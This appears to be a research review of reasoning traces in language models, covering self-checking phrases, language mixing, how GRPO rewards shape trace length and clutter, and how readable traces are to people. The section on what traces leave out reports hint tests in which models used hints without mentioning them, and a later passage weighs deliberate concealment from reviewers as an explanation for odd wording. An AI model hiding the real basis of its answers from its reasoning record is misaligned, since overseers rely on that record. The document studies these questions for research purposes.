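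Another way to test the checking phrases is to forbid them. In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"!*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) stopped models from writing "wait", "hmm", "alternatively", "check" and similar words. Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which was trained by reinforcement learning, wrote 16 percent less on AIME 2024, and its accuracy went from 73.3 to 71.3 percent. On AIME 2025 it wrote 31 percent less, and its accuracy went from 66.7 to 68.0 percent. Each test had 30 problems with five attempts at each, so the model got three fewer attempts right on the 2024 test and two more on the 2025 test, differences that could easily be chance.

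Blocking the words had a larger effect on models that had learned by imitation. Smaller Qwen3 models trained on the output of larger ones lost more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025. Blocking the words also lowered the score of a model that reasons about images from 34.8 to 27.5 percent on one difficult test.

These results show that some models don't need the words, but not that they don't need to check their work. In an example from Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-32B with the words blocked still discarded a false root and tested its solution in both original equations, but it no longer derived the same algebra five times. Some of the repetition may come from the words themselves. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, inserting a single "wait" into a small model's text made the word up to about 100 times as likely over the next 20 positions. Repeated "waits" are therefore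 poor evidence of separate doubts.

A change of approach is more substantial than a "wait". *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* found that such changes were rare and usually went with lower accuracy. GPT-4o detected a change of approach in 6.3 percent of the traces. The study covered over a million traces from Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, working on MATH500, cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding cars out of the way.

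The smallest model was right in 2.6 percent of traces where it changed approach and 16.4 percent of the rest. This comparison exaggerates the harm of changing approach, because over four-fifths of the changes occurred in Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved anyway. On mathematics alone, the figures were 14.4 and 32.7 percent, and the gap shrank to about 8 points when the researchers compared attempts at the same problem. On crosswords, traces with changes were right more often, but that difference could be due to chance.

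The researchers also asked the smallest model again with a prompt that began "Wait, we need to reconsider". Its accuracy on mathematics rose from 32.2 to 40.6 percent. It corrected about 50,600 of 320,000 attempts and made about 23,500 correct ones wrong. Reconsidering can therefore help, even though this model rarely did it usefully by itself. The result may not apply to models like R1, because training raised the mathematics scores of the models in this study by only 4 to 8 points, so they had learned little about reasoning at length.

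### Sentences that steer the answer

Counting changed answers shows how often a check helps, but not which parts of a trace the answer depends on. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the answer depends on each sentence, using a 14-billion-parameter model trained on R1's traces. The study took one correct and one incorrect trace for each of 10 hard MATH problems, each of which the model solved between 25 and 75 percent of the time.

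For each sentence, the researchers had the model continue 100 times from just after it and 100 times from just before it. From the second set, they kept only the continuations in which the model replaced the sentence with one with a different meaning, then compared the final answers with those from the first set. A sentence counted as important if including it changed how often the model reached each answer.

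Sentences that planned the next step, or expressed doubt and turned back, had more influence than calculations. An older method, which interrupts the trace and makes the model answer immediately, had produced the opposite finding. It attributes the result to the calculation that produces it, even if an earlier decision had made that calculation almost certain.

In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits are in 66666, a number written in base 16. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model first got 20. This is wrong because the leading 6 is 110 in binary, not 0110. The chance of a correct final answer kept falling until the thirteenth sentence, where the model switched to converting the number to decimal. It got 419,430, which has 19 binary digits, and flagged the conflict with 20. After rechecking its arithmetic, it explained that leading zeros don't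 count.

Here the text influenced the answer as its meaning would suggest. The decision to convert led to a conversion, and the conflict between two results led to a search for the mistake. That is more than one would expect from Kambhampati and colleagues' view. But the evidence comes from 20 traces by one model that had learned by imitation, the kind Wang and colleagues found most dependent on checking words. Bogdan and colleagues call the work preliminary.

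In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes on two much larger models, R1 and gpt-oss-120b. The probes were small programs that predicted a model's final answer from its activations while it was still writing. On easy questions that mostly tested recall, the probes could identify the answer long before another model could find it in the text. The answer was in effect already settled, though the trace still read as if it were open. On graduate-level science questions that needed several steps, the trace looked much more like real work. Stopping once the probe was confident saved up to 80 percent of the tokens on the easy questions and up to 30 percent on the hard ones, with similar accuracy.

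Backtracking and "aha" moments appeared almost exclusively in responses where the probes showed a large shift in the predicted answer. For these two models, this answers the objection that an "aha" marks no internal change. The result is compatible with Kang and colleagues' finding that most reflection confirms an answer, because they counted all the text after a first answer, and most of that text contains no real change of direction. The result doesn't show that the words caused the shift, since the model may have written them after its prediction changed.

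### What traces and people leave out

A trace can contain useful steps and still omit something that decided the answer. In 2025, Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favored a certain option, and looked at cases in which the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of those cases and R1 in 39 percent. Traces that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity did not explain the omissions. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 open models and found rates from 39.7 to 89.9 percent, with training method and model family mattering more than size. These figures are approximate, since the overall rate varied by as much as 12.9 points depending on how mentions of the hint were judged. The test has also become harder to run on some newer models. Anthropic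 reported that Claude Opus 4 used such hints much less often, leaving fewer cases to examine.

Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that any short text must omit most of what happens inside a model, and that the hint test wrongly counts traces as unfaithful when they are only incomplete because they leave out the hint. When they allowed more computation per question, models mentioned the hint far more often, in up to 90 percent of cases in some settings. They also found that many traces passed other tests of faithfulness despite failing the hint test.

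Whether something appears in a trace seems to depend on whether the model needs to write it down. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (August 2025), METR suggested that a trace is more like a scratchpad for work that needs memory or planning than a story about the model's reasoning. *Unspoken Hints* found that models often used a hint without mentioning it when it simply gave the answer, but frequently mentioned a hint in the form of an equation, which they had to work out. An equation may also just be more noticeable than a single number. Still, the scratchpad account could explain why Anthropic found that models mentioned hints less often on harder questions, where one might expect a fuller trace. A model can copy a suggested answer without any intermediate steps, however hard the question is.

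People also leave out what influenced them. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes a study in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favored the pair on the far right, but explained their choice by the quality of the stockings. None gave the pair's position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had influenced them when asked. The hint test has much the same design, in that researchers know of an influence and check whether the account mentions it.

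Omissions like these therefore can't show that a model's reasoning is unlike a person's. They don't show that it is similar either, since a model and a shopper could miss an influence for different reasons. The shoppers also explained a choice they had already made, whereas a model writes its trace before it answers. A think-aloud protocol is closer to a trace in that respect. Giving people the same questions and hints while they think aloud would show how often they mention a hint that changed their answer.

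## Why traces mix languages and whether mixing helps

Language mixing is easier to test than self-checking, because a program can detect foreign words and prevent a model from writing them. Researchers can then compare the model's accuracy with and without mixing.

### What mixing looks like

Sometimes a trace contains just one foreign word or phrase. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, studied QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba. In one of its English traces, the only Chinese word is "相似" ("similar"), in "相似 triangles". In Chinese traces, the model often used English for technical terms, such as "polynomial long division", and for stock phrases, such as "wait a minute" and "Final Answer".

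A model can also switch languages for a whole passage. QwQ-32B-Preview sometimes did this when it was stuck, for example just after writing in Chinese that the problem might contain a mistake. It often still failed to solve the problem. Other models reason entirely in English about questions in French or Hindi.

Bilingual people also mix languages, which linguists call code-switching. According to *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (Lin and Jurgens, 2026), they switch to quote someone in the original language, to repeat a phrase for emphasis, or to make up for weaker command of one language. Lin and Jurgens collected about 7,000 traces from 15 models and found similar uses. Models often quoted the question in its own language or translated it into a language with more training data.

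But people also switch languages to express their identity, which has no obvious counterpart in a trace. The choice of language in a trace can also be odd, as when questions in Arabic, Hindi and Thai often led to traces mainly in Chinese, which is unrelated to all three and uses a different script. Code-switching is much more common in speech than in writing, so the best human comparison would be bilingual people thinking aloud about the same problems.

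There are three main explanations for why traces mix languages. Mixing may be efficient, because one language can express an idea more briefly or precisely than another. It may come from training text that is mostly in a few languages. Or it may be noise that a reward for correct answers doesn't remove, because mixing rarely affects the answer.

### Which questions lead to mixing

The broadest survey is *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (Wang, Lange and colleagues, 2025). It tested 12 models, including R1, six smaller models trained on R1's output, and models from Alibaba and Google, on two sets of questions. The first set contained logic puzzles in six languages, each with two to eight characters who are either knights, who always tell the truth, or knaves, who always lie. The second contained multiple-choice questions from 18 subjects in 15 languages.

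Software identified the language of each line in a trace, and the researchers measured mixing by entropy:

entropy = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of lines in language i. The entropy is zero if all the lines are in one language, and it rises as they are spread more evenly over more languages. It therefore misses complete switches, since traces entirely in English have an entropy of zero even if the question was in Hindi.

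Models mostly reasoned in the question's language when it was English or Chinese. They mixed languages more when the question was in Arabic, French, Hindi or Japanese, usually by adding English or Chinese. Their final answers were mostly in the question's language.

Mixing also increased with difficulty. For a 70-billion-parameter model trained on R1's output, the average entropy was 0.11 in elementary mathematics, 0.32 in high-school mathematics and 0.39 in college mathematics. The models were not clearly less accurate in science and mathematics than in the humanities, but their entropy was higher there. Some of that difference may come from the measurement, because language-identification software is less reliable on lines that are mostly symbols.

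### Why the switch is usually to English or Chinese

The best evidence that models inherit language mixing from their training data is which languages they switch to. In *When Models Reason in Your Language*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025) told a 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's output which language to reason in. Asked to reason in French about French versions of AIME problems, it used English about 97 percent of the time. Asked to reason in Japanese about Japanese questions, it used Chinese 80 percent of the time and Japanese only 9 percent. The wrong language was nearly always English or Chinese, the two most common languages in the model's training data. If the model were choosing whichever language best expressed each idea, its choices would probably be more varied.

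The same preference appears inside the models. Wang and colleagues used the logit lens, which shows what token a model would produce if its calculation stopped at an intermediate layer. For Hindi questions, the intermediate layers mostly produced Latin-script tokens, and Hindi script appeared only in the last few layers. On harder puzzles, Latin script became more common both in these layers and in the written trace, and the two were correlated at about 0.89 to 0.92 across three models. This fits the idea that the trace reflects an internal preference for English. But the correlations rest on only seven levels of difficulty, and any two quantities that rise with difficulty will be correlated.

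*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) provides more direct evidence about training. The researchers translated GSM8K's grade-school math problems into five languages and trained three small instruction-tuned models with GRPO, rewarding correct answers. The table shows some of the results, in percent.

| Starting model | Language of the problems | Accuracy, before and after | Words in that language, before and after |
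|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 (1 billion parameters) | Chinese | 25.5 → 59.8 | 75.8 → 0.3 |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | Chinese | 62.0 → 69.4 | 95.5 → 94.1 |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | Ukrainian | 53.8 → 70.9 | 82.9 → 0.3 |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | Thai | 58.3 → 74.6 | 94.2 → 84.1 |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) | Thai | 36.6 → 68.3 | 87.2 → 8.3 |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) | Ukrainian | 34.8 → 39.7 | 98.8 → 99.3 |

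OLMo 2, which was pretrained mostly on English text, switched to English for all five languages. Llama and Qwen had been trained on more Chinese text and kept using Chinese. Since the reward was the same, the models' earlier training must account for much of the difference.

The reward still played a part. Llama switched from Ukrainian to English between about steps 100 and 250, as its accuracy rose sharply. If a few early attempts drift into English and succeed more often, GRPO reinforces the English too, so the next attempts contain more of it. Harder problems can start the same process. Qwen kept to Korean when trained only on GSM8K, but after the researchers added harder problems, only 2 percent of the words in its MATH500 traces were Korean.

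Switching to English wasn't always necessary for improvement. Llama improved almost as much in Thai, where it barely switched, as in Ukrainian, where it switched completely. When the researchers made its sampling less random, Llama kept about 80 percent of its words in Ukrainian and still achieved more than half of the original gain. Chance may affect which language the model ends up using, and repeating each run several times would show how much.

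### What reinforcement learning adds

Li and colleagues compared models from different stages of training on the Chinese version of MATH500:

| Model | Main training after pretraining | Problems with a switch | Switches per problem | Tokens not in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | None | 14.8% | 2.0 | 1.42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Fine-tuning and human feedback | 8.8% | 0.4 | 0.23% |
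| QwQ-32B-Preview | Reinforcement learning for reasoning | 77.4% | 7.2 | 4.28% |
| QwQ-32B | Reinforcement learning, later version | 29.2% | 6.2 | 0.48% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Fine-tuning and human feedback | 8.4% | 0.4 | 0.08% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 10.9% | 0.2 | 0.82% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, with a language reward | 27.1% | 4.4 | 0.38% |

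The counts leave out mathematical notation. On English problems, every model in the table switched in less than 1 percent of cases.

Li and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning triggers mixing, but called the conclusion preliminary because the models differ in other ways. Alibaba's models fit it better than DeepSeek's. R1-Zero, which DeepSeek had criticized for mixing, switched on fewer problems than R1, even though R1's training had rewarded it for staying in one language. This may be because Li and colleagues always took each model's most likely next token, which hides less likely switches. R1-Zero switched rarely but wrote longer passages in the other language, while R1 inserted many short phrases.

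Like reinforcement learning, training a model to imitate R1's output can increase mixing. Wang and colleagues found that models trained this way mixed languages more than the models they were built from. On the logic puzzles, average entropy rose from 0.07 for Llama 3.3-70B to 0.23 for the version trained on R1's output.

Li and colleagues also looked at copies of a smaller model saved during reinforcement learning and found that mixing increased as training went on. Among attempts at the same question, those that mixed languages were right more often. GRPO would reinforce mixing under these conditions, whether or not the mixing caused the success.

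### Does mixing itself help?

To test whether mixing languages affects accuracy, Li and colleagues prevented QwQ-32B-Preview from writing English words in response to Chinese questions. Its accuracy on MATH500 fell by 5.6 percentage points. But on fill-in-the-blank problems from China's college entrance examination, the model did better when restricted to Chinese. Its training data probably contained such problems mostly in Chinese, so switching to English may have made that training less useful.

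The drop in accuracy on MATH500 also has more than one possible cause. Blocking English forces the model away from the text it would normally generate, which Li and colleagues acknowledge could lower accuracy in itself. It also prevents the model both from switching languages and from using English at all. Letting the model answer the Chinese questions entirely in English would help separate the effects of these two restrictions.

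Wang and colleagues came close to this test with the logic puzzles. They restricted three models' traces, but not their final answers, to particular scripts. For questions in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, accuracy was lowest when the model had to reason in the question's own script. Restricting the trace to the Latin alphabet or to Chinese characters raised accuracy. For Hindi questions, reasoning in the Latin alphabet raised it by 44 to 115 percent. Allowing both scripts was no better than allowing only one. For English, French and Chinese questions, reasoning in the question's script worked about as well as having no restriction.

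This is the clearest evidence for distinguishing between the explanations. If alternating between languages were useful in itself, allowing two scripts should have worked better than allowing one, but it did not. The benefit seems to come from using a language the model reasons well in. However, script is only a rough measure of language, and the test used a single kind of puzzle.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) also suggests that a trace's language affects accuracy. Models usually answered more accurately from a Swahili or Telugu trace after the researchers had translated it into English. The translation was meant to preserve the reasoning, though it may also have clarified some confused wording.

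Lin and Jurgens found a similar pattern in 80,532 responses from three models and their fine-tuned versions. The odds of a correct answer were about 54 percent higher when the reasoning was mainly in English than when it was mainly in the question's language. Mixed traces were more often correct when they balanced the languages more evenly, and less often correct when they switched frequently. Using words with the right meaning was more strongly associated with correct answers than switching smoothly. These are correlations, so they don't show that changing how a model mixes languages would change its accuracy.

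The argument that mixing languages saves tokens is strongest for individual words. Li and colleagues point out that "undefined" takes one token, while two Chinese equivalents each take two and are more ambiguous. But QwQ-32B-Preview switched languages only about 7 times per Chinese problem, in responses averaging roughly 1,570 tokens. Even if every switch saved a token, responses would be less than half a percent shorter, so mixing more plausibly helps with precision than with length.

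Some language switches may help even if mixing in general doesn't. To find them, Li and colleagues blocked or forced one switch at a time and checked whether the final answer changed. They then trained a probe to predict from the model's activations whether a switch would help, harm or make no difference. As the model wrote, they used the probe to block switches predicted to be harmful and force those predicted to be helpful.

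The probe raised accuracy by 1.6 percentage points on MATH500 and 2.9 on the Chinese examination problems. However, on the examination problems the probe's score for telling helpful switches from harmful ones was practically zero, so it is unclear why accuracy rose. On AIME 2024, the largest gain was 3.3 points, which is one problem out of 30.

### The cost of reasoning in the user's language

A user who reads only Thai can't check a trace in English. To address this, Qi and colleagues began each trace with a statement, in the user's language, that the model would reason in that language. For the 32-billion-parameter model described earlier, this raised the share of AIME traces in the requested language from 46 to 98 percent, but accuracy fell from 26 to 17 percent. On grade-school problems, accuracy rose slightly, from 70.2 to 71.7 percent. The effect on accuracy therefore seems to depend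 on how hard the problem is. In *MET* (2026), a similar restriction on a small Qwen model lowered its score on a test of moral reasoning by about 2 points.

These experiments made models reason in languages they had practiced little. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) compared a reward for reasoning in English with a reward for reasoning in the question's language. Reasoning in English still had an advantage, but a smaller one than in earlier work that didn't train models to reason in the question's language.

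A model weak in a language rarely produces a correct trace in it, so reinforcement learning has little to reward. *LANG* (2026) and *R3S* (2026) both address this by giving the model hints during training. *R3S* also trains the model to understand the question separately from reasoning about it. *R3S* raised accuracy by an average of 10.3 percentage points over ordinary reinforcement learning in the user's language, and nearly all the traces stayed in that language.

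*What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?* (2026) found that fine-tuning made the models reason in the requested language but lowered their accuracy. Fine-tuning on English alone also lowered accuracy, so the language was not the only cause. The next stage, reinforcement learning, didn't lower accuracy further, even when the reward included a term for language. Without that term, the models went back to reasoning in English.

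The gap between languages was still large. In ten languages other than English, the models gave a complete, correct solution with reasoning in the requested language for only 15 to 18 percent of problems, even with 16 attempts. In English, the figure was 93 percent.

### Stray foreign words in OpenAI's models

Noise is a more plausible explanation for isolated foreign words than for whole traces in English. Apollo Research found that 0.55 percent of the tokens in GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning, or about one in 180, were in non-Latin script, compared with 0.016 percent for GPT-5. OpenAI's February 2026 system card for GPT-5.3-Codex also gives a rate of 0.012 percent for a version of GPT-5.2, so the rate had not been climbing steadily. The measure counts scripts, so it misses words from other languages written in Latin script, such as French and Spanish.

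The foreign words often made sense in the surrounding English, so they were not random. But they were more common when the reasoning had broken down into repetitive loops, which is hard to explain if the model mixes languages mainly for efficiency.

Inheritance and noise could account for both observations. A multilingual model learns that an English word and its Chinese translation fit many of the same contexts, so it may give both some probability. Sampling will occasionally pick the Chinese word, and the reward won't discourage this if the answer is right either way. In DeepSeek's test of its language reward, mixing increased without the language reward while accuracy in mathematics stayed about the same, which fits this account. The account doesn't explain why the rate was so much higher in GPT-5.3-Codex than in GPT-5, and OpenAI's card gives no cause.

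A direct test would be to replace a stray foreign word with its English translation and have the model continue many times from each version. If the translation lowered accuracy or made the traces longer, the foreign word was helping the model in a way that its translation could not. If accuracy and length stayed the same, the word was probably noise.

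## How the training signal lengthens, compresses and clutters traces

A stray foreign word can remain in a model's traces after training even if it doesn't help the model, because the reward depends only on the final answer. The method used to update the model from that reward can also make traces longer, terser or more cluttered.

### Why wrong answers grow longer

In its original form, GRPO divides an answer's advantage by the answer's length:

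influence per token = advantage ÷ number of tokens in the answer

If one attempt in a group of four is correct, its advantage is about +1.73 and each wrong attempt's is about −0.58. Dividing by length gives −0.00058 per token for a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens and −0.000058 for one of 10,000, so training discourages each token of the longer answer only a tenth as strongly. Among correct answers, training reinforces each token of a shorter answer more strongly. Over many updates, the model should come to write shorter right answers and longer wrong ones.

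Liu and colleagues identified this bias and argue that it may explain part of the growth in R1-Zero's traces. They checked five open-source implementations of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older reinforcement learning algorithm, and found the same division in all of them, although PPO's published formula doesn't include it. Two of the five came from projects to replicate R1-Zero. Liu and colleagues suspect programmers carried the division over from pretraining, where it does no harm because every block of text has the same length.

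Their correction, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), stops dividing by length. It also stops dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, a step that gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH problems with each version. With the original GRPO, responses kept getting longer even as the reward leveled off. Dr. GRPO prevented this growth and made wrong answers on the test problems much shorter without lowering accuracy.

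Responses still lengthened as the reward rose, though Liu and colleagues show this growth only in graphs and don't quantify it. Length would be expected to rise with reward if longer reasoning solves more problems, so the bias probably doesn't fully explain the longer traces. But the experiment used a small model, and it can't show how much of the growth in R1-Zero's traces would have remained without the bias.

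### What a length penalty removes

Longer traces cost more to generate, so some developers penalize length directly. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) tested a simple version:

reward = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.005 × number of tokens

With the length penalty, a correct answer gets a reward of 0.6 if it has 80 tokens and 0.7 if it has 60. GRPO can magnify such differences. If four correct answers have 60, 80, 80 and 100 tokens, their advantages are about +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, so length matters about as much as correctness would in a group with both right and wrong answers. The advantages are the same if all four answers are wrong, so the penalty trains the model to stop early on questions it can't solve.

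With this penalty, the average GSM8K response from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 78.4 to 29.4 tokens in 50 training steps, and accuracy fell from 53.9 to 35.6 percent. Accuracy also fell on three other sets of arithmetic problems. The responses were already short, so they contained little that the model could safely drop. R1's much longer GSM8K traces could lose nearly half their tokens with little effect on accuracy, so a penalty might reduce the accuracy of a model like R1 much less.

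*Kimi k1.5* (Kimi Team, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes a gentler length penalty, used for a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The penalty depends on where an answer's length falls between the shortest and longest in its group, and the developers added it only after an initial period of training. They also used several methods to make a version that reasons more briefly. It scored 94.6 on MATH500 and 60.8 on AIME, compared with 96.2 and 77.5 for the long-reasoning version. Shorter reasoning seems to lower scores more on harder problems, though the penalty was only one of the differences between the two versions.

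The best evidence on wording comes from *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026), in which Clark, Martin and Mahowald trained a small Qwen model with GRPO to turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences. Most sentences had two correct forms, one a few tokens shorter, for example because it left out an optional "that". People use both forms, and tend to keep "that" when the words after it are hard to predict.

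In every run with a length penalty and no KL penalty, the model settled on the shorter form, leaving out an optional "that" more than 98 percent of the time. Adding a KL penalty slowed the change but did not prevent it. The model also began to leave out "that" more often in phrases it had not been trained on, such as "sure that". Of four unrelated constructions, only possessives shifted toward the shorter form, and only without the KL penalty.

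This experiment shows that a length penalty can change a model's grammar without any instruction to write tersely. But the task required no real reasoning, and the experiment did not cover symbols or arrows. A length penalty favors symbols and arrows only if they save tokens, and most of the abbreviations 1a3orn examined in DeepSeek-V3.2's traces did not save any. Researchers could check the dense notation in Claude's traces the same way, by spelling it out and comparing token counts.

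Clark and colleagues also compared three versions of Olmo 3, an open model. Unusual word pairs were more common in the instruction-tuned version than in the base model, and most common in the reasoning version. The researchers measured finished answers, not traces, and their comparison can't separate the effect of pressure to be brief from other effects of training.

### When stray words survive

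Under GRPO, a stray word in the one correct attempt of four gets the same +1.73 as the useful steps. If the word is useless, however, it is just as likely to appear in any of the three wrong attempts, where it gets −0.58. Its average advantage is therefore zero:

(1/4 × 1.73) − (3/4 × 0.58) ≈ 0

Chance can still move the average. It is typically within about 0.1 of zero after 100 appearances and within about 0.01 after 10,000, so chance matters most for rare words. If early luck makes a word more common, an average of zero doesn't make it rare again, so its frequency can drift without a KL penalty.

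When Clark and colleagues trained a model with neither a length penalty nor a KL penalty, the reward did not favor the longer or the shorter form of a sentence. Even so, by the end of training some runs always used the shorter form and others never did, depending on the random seed.

Stray words can also cancel out within a single group. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL*, measured the probability of each token before and after individual training steps. Nearly half of the tokens moved in the opposite direction to their answer's advantage. The reason is that a token's probability also depends on what training does to the same token elsewhere. This influence is roughly proportional to

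(1 − a) × (1 − b)

where a and b are the probabilities the model gave the token in the two places. If both were 0.2, the value is 0.64. If both were 0.99, it is 0.0001. Tokens therefore affect each other mainly where the model was unsure.

In the simplest case, a word that appears once in each of the four attempts gets +1.73 from the correct attempt and −0.58 from each of the three wrong ones, which cancel out. A word that appears once in the correct attempt and once in a single wrong attempt gets a total of about +1.15. When Cheng and colleagues trained only on correct attempts, much of the reinforcement went to formatting and stock wording. Including the wrong attempts shifted the reinforcement toward words that carried the reasoning.

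This cancellation needs both right and wrong attempts. It weakened when nearly all attempts succeeded or nearly all failed, and when the model made fewer attempts. It can also fail because the software often splits the attempts at one question between separate updates. Keeping them together, and balancing right and wrong attempts, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score on six mathematics tests from 37.8 to 45.0 percent. Qwen3-4B's average rose only from 49.1 to 50.8 percent.

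In practice, some clutter remains. In *Right Answer, Wrong Tokens*, Lou, Xu and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 mark mistakes and other faulty passages in a small Qwen model's correct attempts. Over the first 50 updates, each sample of attempts contained between 1,942 and 3,119 tokens in such passages. Training kept reinforcing these tokens, though the counts don't show whether the same faults recurred. In a simplified decision problem, sharing one reward among all steps did more harm when sequences were longer and groups were smaller.

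Lou and colleagues then changed how they rewarded successful attempts, reducing the reward for tokens that were much less likely than the model expected at that point. Average accuracy on eight tests rose from 28.6 to 31.8 percent for one Qwen model and from 40.6 to 43.8 percent for a larger one. If most of these tokens had been useful, rewarding them less should have lowered accuracy. The gain doesn't show that the traces became easier to read.

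### Six explanations for strange passages

Reinforcement by chance is only one possible source of strange passages. 1a3orn lists six, which may act together or at different times in training.

The model may have developed a more efficient language, in which odd words help it reason better than ordinary ones would. If so, deleting these words should lower accuracy a great deal. The words should also follow Zipf's law, a pattern in human languages in which the second most common word appears about half as often as the most common, the third about a third as often, and so on.

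Alternatively, the passages may be useless, and training may reinforce them only because they appear alongside good reasoning in successful traces. Deleting them should then have little or no effect on performance.

Filler might also help a model that keeps returning to a failed approach find a new one, because a stretch of nonsense puts the old attempt further back in the text. If so, deleting the filler should lower accuracy somewhat, or reduce the number of problems the model solves over many attempts. 1a3orn expects such filler to come in large blocks, and to be less common in models that use software tools, because these models have other ways to break a repetitive pattern.

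Deliberate concealment would predict more strange language where a model expects people to check its reasoning, but 1a3orn considers this explanation unlikely.

If the wording changes through natural drift, the new wording is no better than the old, and keeping a model to human language should not affect its performance. But 1a3orn notes that doing so seems to reduce performance somewhat, as it did in DeepSeek's test of its language reward. This suggests that drift is not the whole explanation, although the loss was small.

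Finally, two learned habits may compete and produce a jumble, as when a distracted person puts the milk in the cupboard and the cereal in the fridge. Such jumbles should occur mainly on unusual questions, such as ones that combine two difficult subjects, and should not become much more common during training. This makes it hard to explain the steady spread of o3's odd vocabulary during training as competition between habits.

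Deleting a passage can't distinguish between all of these explanations. If a word has drifted in meaning but still carries an idea, deleting it could hurt performance as much as if it belonged to a more efficient language. The table therefore adds a second test for each explanation. 1a3orn gave the deletion predictions for efficient language, by-products and clearing the context, and the prediction about unusual questions. The other entries are inferences from the explanations.

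| Explanation | If researchers delete the passage | What else would support it |
|---|---|---|
| More efficient language | Large loss of accuracy | Plain English in its place works less well |
| Natural drift | A loss where the words carry meaning | Plain English works equally well |
| Clearing the context | Some loss | Unrelated filler of the same length works equally well |
| Useless by-product | Little or no loss | Plain English and filler make no difference either |
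| Competing tendencies | Probably little loss | The passages appear mainly on unusual questions |

### What the tests show so far

Outsiders can't edit o3's raw traces and have the model continue from them, so they have tried less direct tests. A LessWrong forum user asked o3 to create a sudoku puzzle and scattered some of the model's own odd words, such as "marinade" and "overshadow", through the request. o3's displayed reasoning did not mention them. When the user inserted random words instead, such as "glitch" and "syntax", o3 commented on them, and they appeared to influence its response.

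The user suggested that o3's odd words might act as meaningless padding. But when another user repeated the request with the random words, o3's output mentioned only wanting a "glitchy feel" and, briefly, near-synonyms of the odd words. Outsiders see a summary of o3's reasoning, which may leave out other remarks about the words. Even if o3 ignores these words in a prompt, they could still have an effect when it writes them itself.

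The first user later found that 100 of the 114 uses of "marinade" in one set of o3's traces were in the phrase "they parted disclaim marinade", and took this as evidence against pure padding. The pattern fits a reinforced habit better than an efficient language, because a word that nearly always appears in the same phrase adds little information.

*R1 CoT illegibility revisited* found that 42 of the 60 least legible R1 traces from a faulty server ended in wrong answers. This suggests that the unreadable text was worse than readable reasoning. nostalgebraist also suspects that including it was no better than leaving it out, but did not test this. Because the server caused the gibberish, the result is weak evidence about odd words a model learned during training.

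Reinforcement learning can develop something like a private code if researchers supply the symbols. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) describes a model that reasons in invented tokens instead of English. After reinforcement learning, the frequencies of these tokens roughly followed Zipf's law, and shuffling them lowered accuracy, so their order mattered. The experiment shows that an efficient code is possible, but because the researchers had first taught the model to use the tokens, it doesn't show that such a code develops unprompted from English.

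A meaningless word can also help if the model associates it with reasoning. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that "Okay" opens 83 percent of the machine-written reasoning traces in Olmo 3's mid-training data. Text that resembles the start of these traces can lead the base model to reason more accurately. The researchers also made "Think duck duck goose" an effective instruction to reason by editing the training data. Cues worked best near the beginning of a response.

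This possibility complicates 1a3orn's deletion test, because removing a cue could lower accuracy even if the word expressed no idea. Jozdien suggested something similar in reply to 1a3orn, and expected that deleting odd words would lower accuracy slightly. Jozdien added that a model might do worse just because the edited trace no longer looks like its own writing.

Deleting ordinary text can also have surprising effects. *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026) tested AI agents on 80 long tasks and found that deleting all their earlier reasoning as they worked raised the average reward from 0.627 to 0.718. That reasoning may still have been useful when the agents wrote it, by guiding actions whose results remained in view. Small deletions sometimes changed the whole course of a task, so a reliable test needs many repetitions. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), removing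 one apparently unimportant token from a question sometimes reduced accuracy to zero and sometimes raised it to nearly 100 percent.

A better experiment would take traces with odd passages and have the model continue many times from four versions of each trace: the original, one with the passage removed, one with it translated into plain English, and one with it replaced by unrelated filler of the same length. Comparing the results would distinguish between most of the explanations in the table. Outside researchers would need an open model that writes the same way, but the team that studied o3's vocabulary did not find that vocabulary in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open model. For now, the developers are in the best position to run the test on o3's odd words and the dense notation in Claude's traces.

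## How well people can follow and use reasoning traces

A reasoning trace can help a model reach the right answer without being much use to a reader. Researchers have measured whether readers find a trace clear, whether they can tell which steps led to which, whether the trace helps them judge the answer, and whether it makes them trust the answer too much. The results often differ across these measures because a fluent explanation of a wrong answer can be both clear and misleading.

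In a survey for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), eight of nine users said they reviewed reasoning traces sometimes or often. The researchers recruited these users for their experience with reasoning models, so ordinary users may review them much less often.

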